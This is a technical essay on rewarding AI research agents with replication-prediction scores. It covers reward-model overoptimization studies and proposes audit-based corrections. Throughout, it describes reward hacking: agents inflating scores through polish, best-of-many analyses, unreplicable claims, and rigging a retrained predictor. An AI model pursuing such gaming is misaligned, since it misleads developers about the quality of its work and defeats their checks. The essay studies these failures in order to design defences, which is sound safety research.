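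A treatment can even improve the surrogate and make the true outcome worse. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) notes that this surrogate paradox is possible even if the two are perfectly correlated. It can also happen in the worked example. Suppose the agent starts by imitating the average human paper, with *m* and *c* both at 0.5, so its score and its true probability of replication are both 0.75. After training on the score, the agent lowers *m* to 0.3 and raises *c* to 2. Its score rises to 0.99, while the true probability falls to 0.65.

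*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions that together rule out the paradox. Applied to a replication predictor, they are:

- Claims with higher scores replicate more often, both with and without the training.
- The training doesn't lower the scores.
- At any given score, claims from the trained agent replicate at least as often as other claims.

A good predictor should meet the first condition on ordinary papers, and successful training will almost automatically meet the second. The worked example fails the third. A high AUC on published papers is no evidence that a real predictor would meet it, because the score did not influence the research in those papers.

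## What systems learn when a learned score is their reward

No published study appears to have trained a research agent with a replication predictor as its reward, or rewritten papers to raise their confidence scores, and then compared the scores with real replications. The claims in the markets run by Chakravorti and colleagues, for instance, all came from human authors who had no reason to try to influence the bots. The evidence on what an agent would learn from such a reward is therefore indirect, and comes from theory and from systems trained on other learned scores.

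Two recent projects come close. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) describes agents that learn to repeat experiments from published papers by writing and running code. A language model grades each attempt on five points: how closely the new figure matches the original, how well the result supports the paper's claim, whether the experiment tests what the paper describes, how well the agent used its computing budget, and whether it followed its instructions without cheating. The grader can inspect the code, its history and a record of everything the agent did. This is much more information than a replication predictor has, and it could reveal that an agent ran twenty analyses and reported the best.

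This reward favors agreement with the published result. An agent that correctly found that a result doesn't hold up would lose marks on the first two points. The training may produce agents that are good at replicating results, but it doesn't reward new claims that hold up.

The other project, *ReplicatorBench* (2026), tests agents on 39 attempts to replicate claims from the social and behavioural sciences, and grades 3,128 intermediate steps. It measures how well agents replicate and doesn't train them on a predictor's scores.

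### Reward-model overoptimization

Reward models, the best-studied learned rewards, predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Developers use them to train chatbots because people can't judge every answer a chatbot writes during training. Training for too long leads to what researchers call overoptimization, where the reward model's score keeps rising but the answers stop improving or get worse.

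In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured the effect in 2022 on models of the GPT-3 generation. Human judgments were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so they let a large reward model stand in for people:

1. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters marked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. Its score counted as the true quality of an answer.
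2. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on up to 90,000 of these comparisons.
3. They optimised a language model against a proxy.
4. They scored the resulting answers with the gold model, which had no part in the optimisation.

One of their optimisation methods was best-of-*n* selection, which takes the answer with the highest proxy score from *n* answers written by the language model. A research agent would do the same if it wrote many versions of a paper and kept the one that scored best.

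To measure how hard they had optimised, the researchers used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the optimised model gives the same mix of answers as the starting model and grows as the two drift apart. For best-of-*n* it equals ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. They defined the distance *d* as its square root, and found that the gain in gold score follows

*d*(*α* − *βd*).

Here *α* is how fast quality improves at first, and *β* is how fast the improvement wears off. The gain is largest at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and returns to zero at *d* = *α*/*β*. The researchers chose this formula from results with *n* up to 1,000, then used it to predict results for *n* up to 60,000 before running the experiment.

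The table compares two invented proxies, both with *α* = 1. The better one has a *β* of 0.25 and the worse one has a *β* of 0.5. Gains are in standard deviations of the gold score.

| Answers to choose from (*n*) | Distance *d* | True gain, better proxy | True gain, worse proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 | −0.52 |
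| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 | −1.84 |

Choosing from 147 answers is ideal with the better proxy, but with the worse one it eliminates the whole gain, and the ideal number is only about six. This difference wouldn't be visible in the proxy scores, because they rise throughout. If they rise by one point per unit of distance, both proxy scores are up by 3.16 in the last row.

Training the proxy on more comparisons improved the gold scores and reduced overoptimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Replication predictors beat chance with only a few hundred labels, so this threshold doesn't apply to them directly, but it suggests that they are among the weaker proxies.

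Gao and colleagues attribute the eventual drop in quality mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data, which is the extremal form of Goodhart's law. Normally distributed noise can't explain the drop, because it only makes the true score rise more slowly than the proxy score. In their experiments, penalising the model for moving away from its starting point worked no better than stopping the training early.

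### How far the labels allow an agent to go

The 2022 experiments did not produce a clean rule for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, provide one. They consider a model that chooses among possible answers whose true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*. The expected gain over the starting model can't exceed

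*σ*√(2 min{*K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*)}),

where *K* is the KL divergence, *M* is the number of comparisons and *p* is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. A low *p* means that comparisons made for one question help little with another.

The formula caps a model's gain at the lower of two limits. One is set by how far the model moves from its starting point, so a model that stays close can't gain much, however good the reward. The other is set by the labels, and moving further can't raise it. Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing *K* in line with ln(*pM*), because a smaller *K* wastes information and a larger one risks overoptimization. They tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, smaller proxies and up to 300,000 comparisons, and the predicted curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gains.

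Suppose 400 replication labels were as informative as 400 comparisons between answers. If every label were relevant to every new claim, *K* could be about ln 400, or 6, which corresponds to choosing the best of roughly 1,100 drafts. If only one label in a hundred were relevant, *K* could be about ln 4, or 1.4, which corresponds to choosing the best of ten. These estimates are rough because the rule leaves out constants and replication labels are not comparisons between answers. But they show why it matters whether labels from social psychology are relevant to claims in education.

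Adding labels raises the upper limit on the gain slowly. In the same example, increasing the number of labels from 400 to 40,000 would raise the limit by a third if every label were relevant, and would roughly double it if one in a hundred were.

### Stronger and weaker judges

Newer systems often replace the reward model with a rubric, a list of things a good answer should contain. A language model, called the verifier, checks the answer against each item, and the share of items it accepts becomes the reward. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions with either a weak or a strong verifier. They graded the answers with a panel of three frontier models not used in training. Before training, the weak verifier agreed with the panel on 83% of rubric items in medicine and 76% in science,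 while the strong verifier agreed on 92% in both.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers counted the items that the verifier had newly accepted but all three panel members rejected.

| Verifier | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

With the weak verifier, the reward rose sharply while the panel's scores improved much less and then levelled off. Scores on HealthBench, an outside medical test, peaked at step 200, and by step 450 the model had lost a quarter of its gain. With the strong verifier, the panel's scores tracked the reward closely, and HealthBench scores were still improving at the end. Quality rose with the reward in these runs, at least as far as the rubrics could measure it.

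The rubrics also favored answers that the panel judged worse overall. With the rubric, the panel preferred the strong-verifier medical model's answers to the untrained model's on 86% of questions, but when it judged overall quality without the rubric, it preferred the untrained model's on 78%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on things an answer should include, and only 9% was on things it should avoid, such as errors.

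A replication predictor has a similar gap, because it gives no credit for asking an important question.

The panel members are language models too and may share the verifiers' blind spots. The panel agreed with human experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another.

### Research plans, ideas and papers

A few teams have trained systems on learned judgments of research. The best evidence that this can improve real quality comes from *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025). The team used published papers to create research goals, each with a rubric for judging a plan. One model learned to write plans, and a frozen copy of it graded them. The copy's grades were useful because it had the rubric and the plan writer did not.

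For the independent check, 25 machine-learning experts spent 225 hours comparing plans for 100 goals. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time, and its plans scored 7.9 out of 10 on average, against 7.3 for the untrained model's.

| Criterion | How often experts preferred the trained model's plan |
|---|---|
| Meets the stated requirements | 77% |
| Likely to lead to better results | 73% |
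| Sound and thorough | 73% |
| Clear to carry out | 44% |
| Feasible | 36% |

The plans became more thorough but also more complicated. The grader was poor at judging cost and effort, so it kept rewarding extra steps. In early runs the plans also became much longer, until the developers set a limit of 750 words.

The grader's scores kept rising throughout training, but after about 120 steps the scores from a stronger model, Claude 4 Sonnet, began to diverge from them. Goel and colleagues used the version from step 100, so the experts never saw plans from the later stage. Their success depended partly on using a stronger model's scores to decide when to stop training. Nobody carried out the plans, so the experts' view that they would lead to better results is a prediction.

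The citation-based system in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* had far more training data. Its judge learned from 720,341 pairs of papers, each matched by field and time, and the version used as a reward picked the more cited paper 77% of the time. The judge also did well on papers published after its training period. After training on this reward, the larger of two idea generators beat its untrained version on 81.5% of test papers, and the smaller one did so on 76.5%.

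These results are weaker evidence than the expert study, because three language models decided which ideas were better and nobody tested any of the ideas. In a control run, the developers used a judge with no citation training as the reward, and the larger generator still won 73% of the time, although that judge had picked the more cited paper in only 58% of pairs. The citation data therefore added 8.5 percentage points to the win rate, and most of the advantage over an even split came from training against a language model of any kind. Even without citation training, the judge's scores may have partly reflected the quality of the ideas. Or the generator may have learned to produce ideas that language models rate highly, and language models also did the final judging.

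*CycleResearcher* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) went furthest towards rewarding whole papers. Its developers trained an automated reviewer on the reviews of 4,189 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and used its scores to train a model that writes papers. The automated reviewer's scores were closer than a single human reviewer's to the average of the other reviewers' scores, and it made the right accept-or-reject decision 74% of the time. To save time, the developers had the writing model make up its experimental results, so the reward could not depend on whether a finding was real.

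| Papers | Automated reviewer's score | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist, an earlier system | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| CycleResearcher, one paper per topic | 5.4 | Not measured |
| CycleResearcher, best of 100 | 7.0 | 4.8 |
| Accepted conference papers | 5.7 | 6.4 |

The automated reviewer scored the best-of-100 papers 1.3 points above accepted papers, while human reviewers scored them 1.6 points below. Three experts scored the generated papers and ICLR's own reviewers scored the accepted ones, but that difference probably doesn't explain a reversal this large. The automated reviewer did rank the two AI systems in the same order as the experts. Without human scores for the unselected papers, it isn't clear whether choosing the best of 100 yielded better papers at all.

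Other studies suggest that the problem extends beyond this reviewer. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), automated reviewers gave machine-written papers higher scores than human papers on the same topics, and human reviewers did not share this preference. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports that automated rewriting alone raised the scores of 60 conference papers by an average of 0.45 points.

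### Would a replication predictor do better or worse?

| Judge | Labels for the task | Accuracy | What the agent can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation judge | 720,341 pairs of papers | 77% | Title and abstract of an idea |
| CycleResearcher's reviewer | Reviews of 4,189 papers | 74% | The whole paper, including its results |
| Replication predictors | About 100 to 430 outcomes | Mostly 57% to 71% | Wording, reported statistics or study design |

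The accuracies come from different tasks, so only large differences between them mean much.

Replication predictors are at a disadvantage because they have little training data. The citation judge was trained on about 1,800 times as many labels as the system built by Chakravorti and colleagues. An agent rewarded by a predictor trained on so few labels should reach the point of overoptimization sooner.

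Their lower accuracy is also a disadvantage, but a smaller one than it might seem. Some of a replication predictor's errors occur because real effects fail to replicate by chance. An agent can't exploit these errors because nothing in the paper indicates when they will happen. The weak verifier made systematic errors, such as accepting answers that met only half of a requirement, and a model can learn to exploit those. How exploitable a predictor is depends on how many of its errors are systematic, which its accuracy on published papers doesn't measure.

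**Ease of changing the input** depends on the predictor. A text predictor's input is about as easy to change as an automated reviewer's, because an agent can rewrite a paper with almost no effort. A predictor that uses only verified facts about the study's design would be harder to fool than any of the judges above, since the agent would have to recruit more participants to raise the sample size, for example. Systems like that of Chakravorti and colleagues fall in between, combining statistics with facts about the authors and the journal. Some of these features will be the same for every paper an agent writes, so they can't affect which of its papers score best, and training will act on the features the agent can change.

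Replication predictors also have the advantage that a replication can eventually show whether a score was right, while no experiment can settle whether an idea was in good taste. Developers could use a sample of real replications, as Goel and colleagues used a stronger grader, to find out when the score diverges from the truth.

On balance, the evidence suggests that an agent trained with today's predictors as its reward would improve at first and then learn to exploit the score, probably early in training. This forecast is uncertain because none of these systems was rewarded for findings that anyone could replicate.

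### A direct test

Researchers could test the reward directly in two stages. The first stage needs no new replications and no training. It asks how much an agent could raise a predictor's scores through wording alone:

1. Choose papers with known replication outcomes that the predictor's developers kept out of its training data.
2. Have a language model write 100 new versions of each paper. The methods, data, statistics and claim must stay the same, and a checker who doesn't know the scores or outcomes rejects any version that changes them.
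3. Score the original, one version chosen at random, the best of 10 versions and the best of 100.
4. Compare each set of scores with the replication outcomes.

New wording can't change the outcome of a replication that has already taken place, so any average rise in the scores is undeserved unless the originals scored too low. The randomly chosen version shows whether machine editing raises scores in general. The best-of-10 and best-of-100 versions show how much more an agent could raise them by picking the highest-scoring version.

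Suppose the best of 100 versions of every paper scores 0.13 higher than the original. The ranking of papers would not change, but the Brier score of a perfectly calibrated predictor with the resolution estimated for Round 2 of the public competition would worsen from 0.222 to 0.239. Developers could correct this by subtracting 0.13 from every score. The harm would be greater if papers that failed to replicate gained more than papers that succeeded. In Round 2, the scores of the two groups centred only about 0.1 apart, so an extra gain of 0.1 for the failures would remove most of the predictor's ability to tell them apart.

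A modest number of papers would be enough to measure the average rise in score, because each rewritten paper is compared with its own original. If the change in score varied between papers with a standard deviation of 0.1, 130 papers would give a standard error of less than 0.01. However, a predictor built on a recent language model may have memorised SCORE's published outcomes. If it recognised a rewritten paper, it might give nearly the same score as before, and the test would make it look harder to fool than it is.

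Rewriting can't show whether an agent would also run better studies, so the second stage would train agents in a simulated field where the researchers have set the true effects. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a precedent in CHERRL, a testbed that plants known biases in a language-model judge so that researchers can watch how a model learns to exploit them during training.

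A simulated field could work like this:

1. The researchers decide which hypotheses are true and how large each effect is. A program generates data for any study of them.
2. Simulated authors, some careful and some careless, run studies and write papers. Journals publish mostly significant results.
3. The researchers replicate 400 of the published claims in the simulation and train several predictors on the outcomes. One uses only design features, another uses reported statistics and a third uses the text.
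4. Research agents get a fixed budget, which they can spend on participants, extra analyses or rewriting. Each agent trains on the scores of one predictor.
5. At regular intervals, the researchers record the average confidence score and the average true probability of replication.

The last step is easy, because anyone who knows the true effect can calculate how often a replication would succeed. This calculation would distinguish an agent that recruits more participants from one that picks the best of 20 analyses, even if a predictor based on p-values gave them similar scores. The researchers should also record sample sizes and the number of analyses behind each claim, to see how the agents raised their scores.

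Two control groups would make the results easier to interpret. An agent rewarded with the true probability would show how much improvement is possible. Mahmoud and colleagues point to earlier work in which models improved substantially even with spurious rewards, so a second agent, rewarded at random, would show how much of the improvement comes from training itself.

Repeating the experiment with 4,000 and 40,000 labels would show how much data a predictor needs before its score is safe to use as a reward, and how long it stays safe. Lowering the price of participants would test whether agents still rewrite when honest work is cheap.

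A bad result in the simulation would be more informative than a good one. If agents learned to exploit the score in a simple field with a few planted shortcuts, they could probably do so with real papers, which contain many more. If they learned to run better studies, developers would still have to check whether real papers offer easier ways to raise the score that the simulation left out.

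## Correcting predicted scores with real replications

A developer can use a confidence score to set the reward for most claims, and run audit replications of a few randomly chosen claims to correct the score's errors.

Let *f* be a claim's confidence score and *y* the outcome of a replication, 1 for success and 0 for failure. The developer audits each claim with probability *q*, and *A* is 1 for an audited claim and 0 for any other. The agent's reward is

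*f* + (*A*/*q*)(*y* − *f*).

Suppose the developer audits 5% of claims, and a claim has a score of 0.80.

| What happens | Reward |
|---|---|
| No audit | 0.80 |
| Audit, and the claim replicates | 0.80 + 20 × 0.20 = 4.80 |
| Audit, and the claim fails | 0.80 − 20 × 0.80 = −15.20 |

The corrections are so large because each audited claim stands in for 20 claims, 19 of which nobody checks.

### Why surface cues earn nothing on average

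Take one claim whose score is already fixed, and let *y* be the result that a replication would give, whether or not anyone runs it. The developer chooses audits at random, so *A* averages *q* whatever *f* and *y* are, and *A*/*q* averages 1. The average reward is therefore

*f* + 1 × (*y* − *f*) = *y*.

The predicted score cancels out. Whether a replication succeeds depends partly on chance, so the last step is to average over *y*, which gives the claim's true probability of replication. The proof requires no assumptions about the predictor, so it holds even if the agent has worked out exactly how to fool it.

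The invented agent that could polish its style with little effort reached a confidence score of 0.99, although only 65% of its claims replicated. With 5% audits, each of those claims earns 0.99 if it isn't audited, 1.19 if it passes an audit and −18.81 if it fails one, for an average reward of 0.65. Polishing still takes effort but no longer raises the average reward, so the agent does best to stop polishing and improve its methods until 75% of its claims replicate. It would make the same choice if its reward were the true probability of replication.

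The result depends on the developer fixing the score before choosing which claims to audit, hiding that choice from the agent until the claim is final, and getting an outcome for every claim chosen.

### The cost in noise

The random factor *A*/*q* has a variance of (1 − *q*)/*q*, so auditing adds a variance of (*y* − *f*)²(1 − *q*)/*q* to the reward for a claim. The average of (*y* − *f*)² over many claims is the Brier score. The added variance is therefore

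Brier score × (1 − *q*)/*q*.

At an audit rate of 5%, this is 19 times the Brier score. The table assumes that half the claims replicate. Its last column gives the audit rate at which a constant score of 0.5 would add as much noise.

| Score in the reward | Brier score | Added variance | Standard deviation | Equivalent audit rate with a constant 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0.50 | 9.5 | 3.1 | 2.6% |
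| Always 0.5 | 0.25 | 4.75 | 2.2 | 5.0% |
| Typical Round 2 model, if perfectly calibrated | 0.222 | 4.2 | 2.1 | 5.6% |
| Model that meets the competition's target | 0.20 | 3.8 | 1.9 | 6.2% |

A constant score of 0.5 halves the reward's variance compared with rewarding only successful audits. Using current predictors instead of the constant reduces the variance very little further. Even a predictor that met the Center for Open Science's target would reduce it only as much as about 12 extra replications per 1,000 claims. Scores from nearly half the teams in the competition's last round would have made the reward noisier than a constant score would.

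Better predictors would lower the added variance, but even with the lowest Brier scores possible given chance failures, about 0.06 to 0.18, it would still be between 1.1 and 3.4.

Suppose 65% of claims from one research method replicate and 75% from another. With a constant score of 0.5 and 5% audits, this noise means a developer would need about 7,800 claims from each method, about 390 of them audited, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the developer replicated every claim, about 330 per method would be enough. If predictions with a Brier score of 0.20 replaced the constant score, the developer would need about 315 aud​its per method. Auditing only a sample therefore requires the agent to write far more claims but hardly changes the number of real replications, because nearly all the information still comes from the replications.

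If each audit cost as much as IFP estimates the cancer biology project cost per paper, 780 audits would cost about $41 million. Audits of computer experiments, though, might cost almost nothing.

### Correcting the average of a group

The same correction gives much more precise results for a group of claims than for a single one. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, use it to estimate averages and other quantities from many predictions and a few real measurements. For an average, the method has three steps:

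1. Average the predictions for all cases.
2. In a random sample with known outcomes, find how far the predictions are too high or too low on average.
3. Subtract that error, which they call the rectifier, from the first average.

Suppose an agent's 1,000 claims have an average score of 0.80, and 55% of 50 randomly audited claims replicate. If the audited claims also average 0.80, the rectifier is 0.25 and the corrected replication rate is 0.55. If they average 0.84, the rectifier is 0.29 and the corrected rate is 0.51. The corrected rate is lower in the second case because the audited claims happened to be slightly more promising than the full set.

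The scores don't make the estimate much more precise, though. From the 50 audits alone, the 95% confidence interval is 0.55 ± 0.138. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.10 and the median AUC from Round 2 of the competition, prediction-powered inference narrows this to about ± 0.133, about as much as four more audits would. Poor predictions can widen the interval. *PPI++* (2023) notes this problem and avoids it by relying less on predictions when they are inaccurate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) finds that corrected automatic judgments are more precise than human labels alone only under some conditions, and that the range of these conditions widens as the judge becomes more accurate.

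Fifty audits are still enough to show that this agent's scores are seriously inflated, since the interval for the gap runs from about 12 to 38 percentage points. A developer could reasonably stop training because of this result. Separate estimates for ten fields would be much less reliable, because each would use only five audits. *Empirical Bayes Rebiasing* (2026) proposes borrowing information across related groups when each group has little data.

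Subtracting 0.25 from every score would make the average reward right but leave the incentive to game the score, because a polished claim would still earn more than an equally sound plain one from the same group. The correction for individual claims removes this advantage but adds noise.

### Choosing which claims to audit

*Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) uses the same formula as the audited reward, averaged over many cases, but lets the audit probability vary by case. The method audits more often where the model is unsure, and in some experiments it needed over 80% fewer labels than classical methods. With equal audit probabilities, it becomes prediction-powered inference.

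Auditing uncertain claims more often would help less with current replication predictors, because most of their scores are close to 0.5 and so suggest similar uncertainty. It could also make training worse. Suppose the audit probability averages 5% and is proportional to the score's distance from 0 or 1, whichever is closer, and the average claim has a score of 0.4 or 0.6. A claim scored 0.99 then has a 1 in 800 chance of an audit, and if it is audited and fails to replicate, the reward is about −791. The reward is still correct on average, but an agent could train for a long time before a single audit exposed its inflated scores. A minimum audit probability would limit this problem.

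Choosing cases to label adaptively doesn't always save labels either. In *Pro-Active Inference*, Wu (2026) proposes repeatedly choosing the next case to label, but reports that the added adaptivity sometimes reduces efficiency in comparisons with simpler methods, including uniform sampling.

### Keeping the correction intact during training

Reinforcement-learning systems often rescale rewards before learning from them, which can undo the correction. *RLPR* (2025), for example, limits its rewards to the range from 0 to 1. With that limit, the agent that scores 0.99 would receive an average reward of 0.97, even though 65% of its claims replicate. The more careful agent, which scores 0.65 and whose claims replicate 75% of the time, would receive only 0.66.

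Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method, has a similar problem. It scores several answers to the same question by subtracting the group's average reward from each answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. With eight drafts and 5% audits, 66% of groups contain no audited draft. In those groups, dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences in score, including those due to polish. In a group with a single failed audit, the same division shrinks the large correction to at most 2.65 standard deviations. The correction therefore no longer cancels the gain from polish, and training rewards polish again.

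*ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies this rescaling to true and predicted rewards separately, then combines the resulting training updates. But the method needs true rewards for every answer in a labelled group, so auditing one group of eight drafts could take eight replications.

They also question whether a correction should remove all bias, because with few true labels, an unbiased correction stays noisy no matter how many predictions the developer adds. Their method therefore applies only part of the correction, and more of it when the predictions seem more biased.

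For a research agent, the simplest version multiplies the audit correction by a strength *a* between 0 and 1. The average reward is then (1 − *a*) times the score plus *a* times the true probability, and the variance from auditing falls to *a*² times its value at *a* = 1.

| Correction strength | Agent's confidence score | Claims that replicate | Variance from auditing, for the same Brier score |
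|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 65% | None |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 70% | One quarter |
| 1 | 0.65 | 75% | Full |

Correcting at half strength gives half the improvement with a quarter of the variance, but it is a bad choice if gaming takes very little effort. In the version of the example where the agent has a fixed amount of effort, it puts that effort into polish first unless the correction strength is above 0.77.

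Frankel and colleagues' experiments support partial correction. They trained a reward model with human labels for 1% of the data and a teacher that gave the wrong label 20% of the time. Partial correction gave 77% accuracy, compared with 70% for an unbiased correction and 64% for the human labels alone. However, the teacher's errors were random, so there was no pattern to exploit. In another test, partial correction gained 5 points over human labels alone even when the teacher was no better than chance. Some of the benefit must therefore come from something other than the teacher's accuracy.

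### Scoring the plan before the results exist

Developers can also make the score itself harder to game by basing it on a registered plan, which fixes the sample, outcome and analysis before the agent collects data. The agent then can't raise its score by trying 20 analyses and reporting the best, but it can still do so by planning a larger study.

The main weakness of scoring a plan is that the predictor loses the p-value and effect size, its most useful information. It also has to score studies that will find nothing, and predictors have almost no training data on those.

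Registration works only if someone checks that the final paper follows the plan. *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research* (Barnett, Zardo and Graves, 2018) cites a project that checked 67 trials in leading medical journals and found that 58 of them reported outcomes different from those in their protocols. An agent could also register 20 plans and write up only the one that worked, so the developer would need a record of every plan and its result.

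### Using only features that matter

A second defence is to give the predictor only features that causally affect replicability, such as a verified sample size. Rewriting the paper then doesn't change the score. But it is hard to know which features qualify, because that takes causal knowledge that published papers alone generally can't provide.

Removing a cue can also make a predictor less accurate. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested removing length bias from an automatic judge of summaries. Humans scored longer summaries higher, with a correlation of 0.79, and after the correction the judge's success at finding the best summaries fell from 0.52 to 0.43. Similarly, a detailed methods section might be a sign of careful work, even though adding words doesn't improve a study.

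This loss of accuracy matters much less when audits correct the reward. If removing the text raised the Brier score from 0.222 to 0.24, the added variance at a 5% audit rate would rise from 4.2 to 4.6. A developer would need about 8% more audits to offset that, which seems worthwhile for a score that is harder to game.

### Retraining on the agent's own claims

An agent's audited claims can teach the predictor to tell good methods from polish, because some of those claims are polished but lack good methods. Retraining would lower the weight on polish once enough polished claims had failed to replicate. Learning from occasional feedback on an agent's own behaviour has a precedent. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots with human feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions.

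But replication labels arrive slowly, and the agent can move on to another cue before the predictor learns to discount the last one. An agent may also influence what the predictor learns. For example, it could write many polished papers about obvious effects, which would teach the predictor to associate polish with replication. It could then use the same polish on weak findings. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* calls a learning process "unriggable" if an agent can't steer it towards a reward that is easier to earn. Retraining the predictor on claims the agent chose doesn't automatically meet this condition.

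If the developer retrains the predictor on an audited claim and then uses the new score to correct that claim's reward, the predictor may have memorised the outcome, which would make its error look smaller than it is on unaudited claims. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) shows how to use the same small set of labels for both training and correction. The basic idea is to measure errors only on claims the model didn't train on, and to rotate which claims those are.

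### Penalising unfamiliar claims

The developer can also lower the reward for claims that are far from the predictor's training data. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) calls a reward model a "proxy" if it predicts well on its dataset, but that is only weak evidence of how it will perform on unfamiliar cases. The penalty would discourage the agent from polishing its claims beyond anything found in ordinary papers.

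The penalty wouldn't stop gaming that stays within the range of the training data, and such gaming was enough to inflate the score in the worked example. It would also discourage unusual work that is better than the studies in the training data, such as a study with 100,000 participants or a careful report of no effect.

### Rerunning the analysis

A developer can replace part of the prediction with a direct check of the data. Holtdirk and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 the claim, the paper and the data for each of 180 studies. For some studies, the data came from a replication because the original data weren't available. The model wrote and ran its own analysis five times without seeing the authors' code. Model fees were capped at $5 per run, or $25 per study.

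The model produced a usable effect size for 169 studies. The comparison with human analysts covers the 82 of them that people had also reanalysed.

| Agreement with the published result | Model, 169 studies | Model, 82 studies | Human analysts, 82 studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same conclusion | 80% | 95% | 83% |
| Effect size within 0.05 standard deviations | 24% | 40% | 28% |

The model's higher agreement doesn't prove that it was more accurate than people. Holtdirk and colleagues note that the human analysts could choose their own approach, while the model may have stayed closer to the paper. The model's effect sizes correlated at 0.46 with the published ones but only 0.11 with those from the human analysts.

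The paper's text made little difference to the model's accuracy. The model came within 0.05 of the published effect for 24% of studies with the full paper, 24% without the methods section and 22% with only the abstract. This is the most encouraging result for a reward, because an agent would probably gain little by polishing its prose. But it also suggests that the check does little to show whether authors followed the methods they described.

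Reanalysis can't replace a replication, though. If an agent tries 20 outcomes and reports the one that reached significance by chance, a second analysis of the same data will probably find the same effect. Holtdirk and colleagues warn that authors might optimise papers to pass automated checks, and that language models make it easier to search through many analyses. A developer could catch some chance findings by withholding half the dataset from the agent and testing its claims on that half. This would take little extra work, but any confound in the dataset would affect both halves.

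### What random audits do not fix

The audited reward is correct on average only for the outcome the audits measure. If replications have 64% power, an agent earns 0.64 on average for claiming a real effect. It could earn more by choosing effects so large that every replication would detect them, even if they were less interesting.

Audits also can't fix a poor success criterion, such as a significance test that ignores exaggeration. Removing the predictor's errors makes the agent pursue that criterion more directly.

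Replicators won't finish every audit, as SCORE showed. If the developer keeps the original score when an audit is unfinished, an agent can protect an inflated score by making claims that nobody can replicate. Counting unfinished audits as failures closes this loophole but penalises honest work on subjects that are hard to study.

Finally, the agent gets the score at once but may not get the correction from an audit for months or years, and by then it may have trained on thousands of uncorrected rewards. When the correction arrives, a single unlucky failure can outweigh many ordinary rewards. Smaller training steps and larger batches would limit the damage but also slow learning.

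Human researchers may respond to audits more quickly than research agents. In a simulation of 100 competing laboratories by Barnett and colleagues, research quality avoided collapse in 95% of runs when 1.94% of papers were audited, but in only 0.2% of runs without audits. Most of the benefit came from assuming that audited laboratories, and others connected to them, would then work more carefully. A research agent won't do this unless its training produces that response. The simulated auditors also knew each laboratory's true rate of false findings, which a developer can't learn from a few noisy replications.
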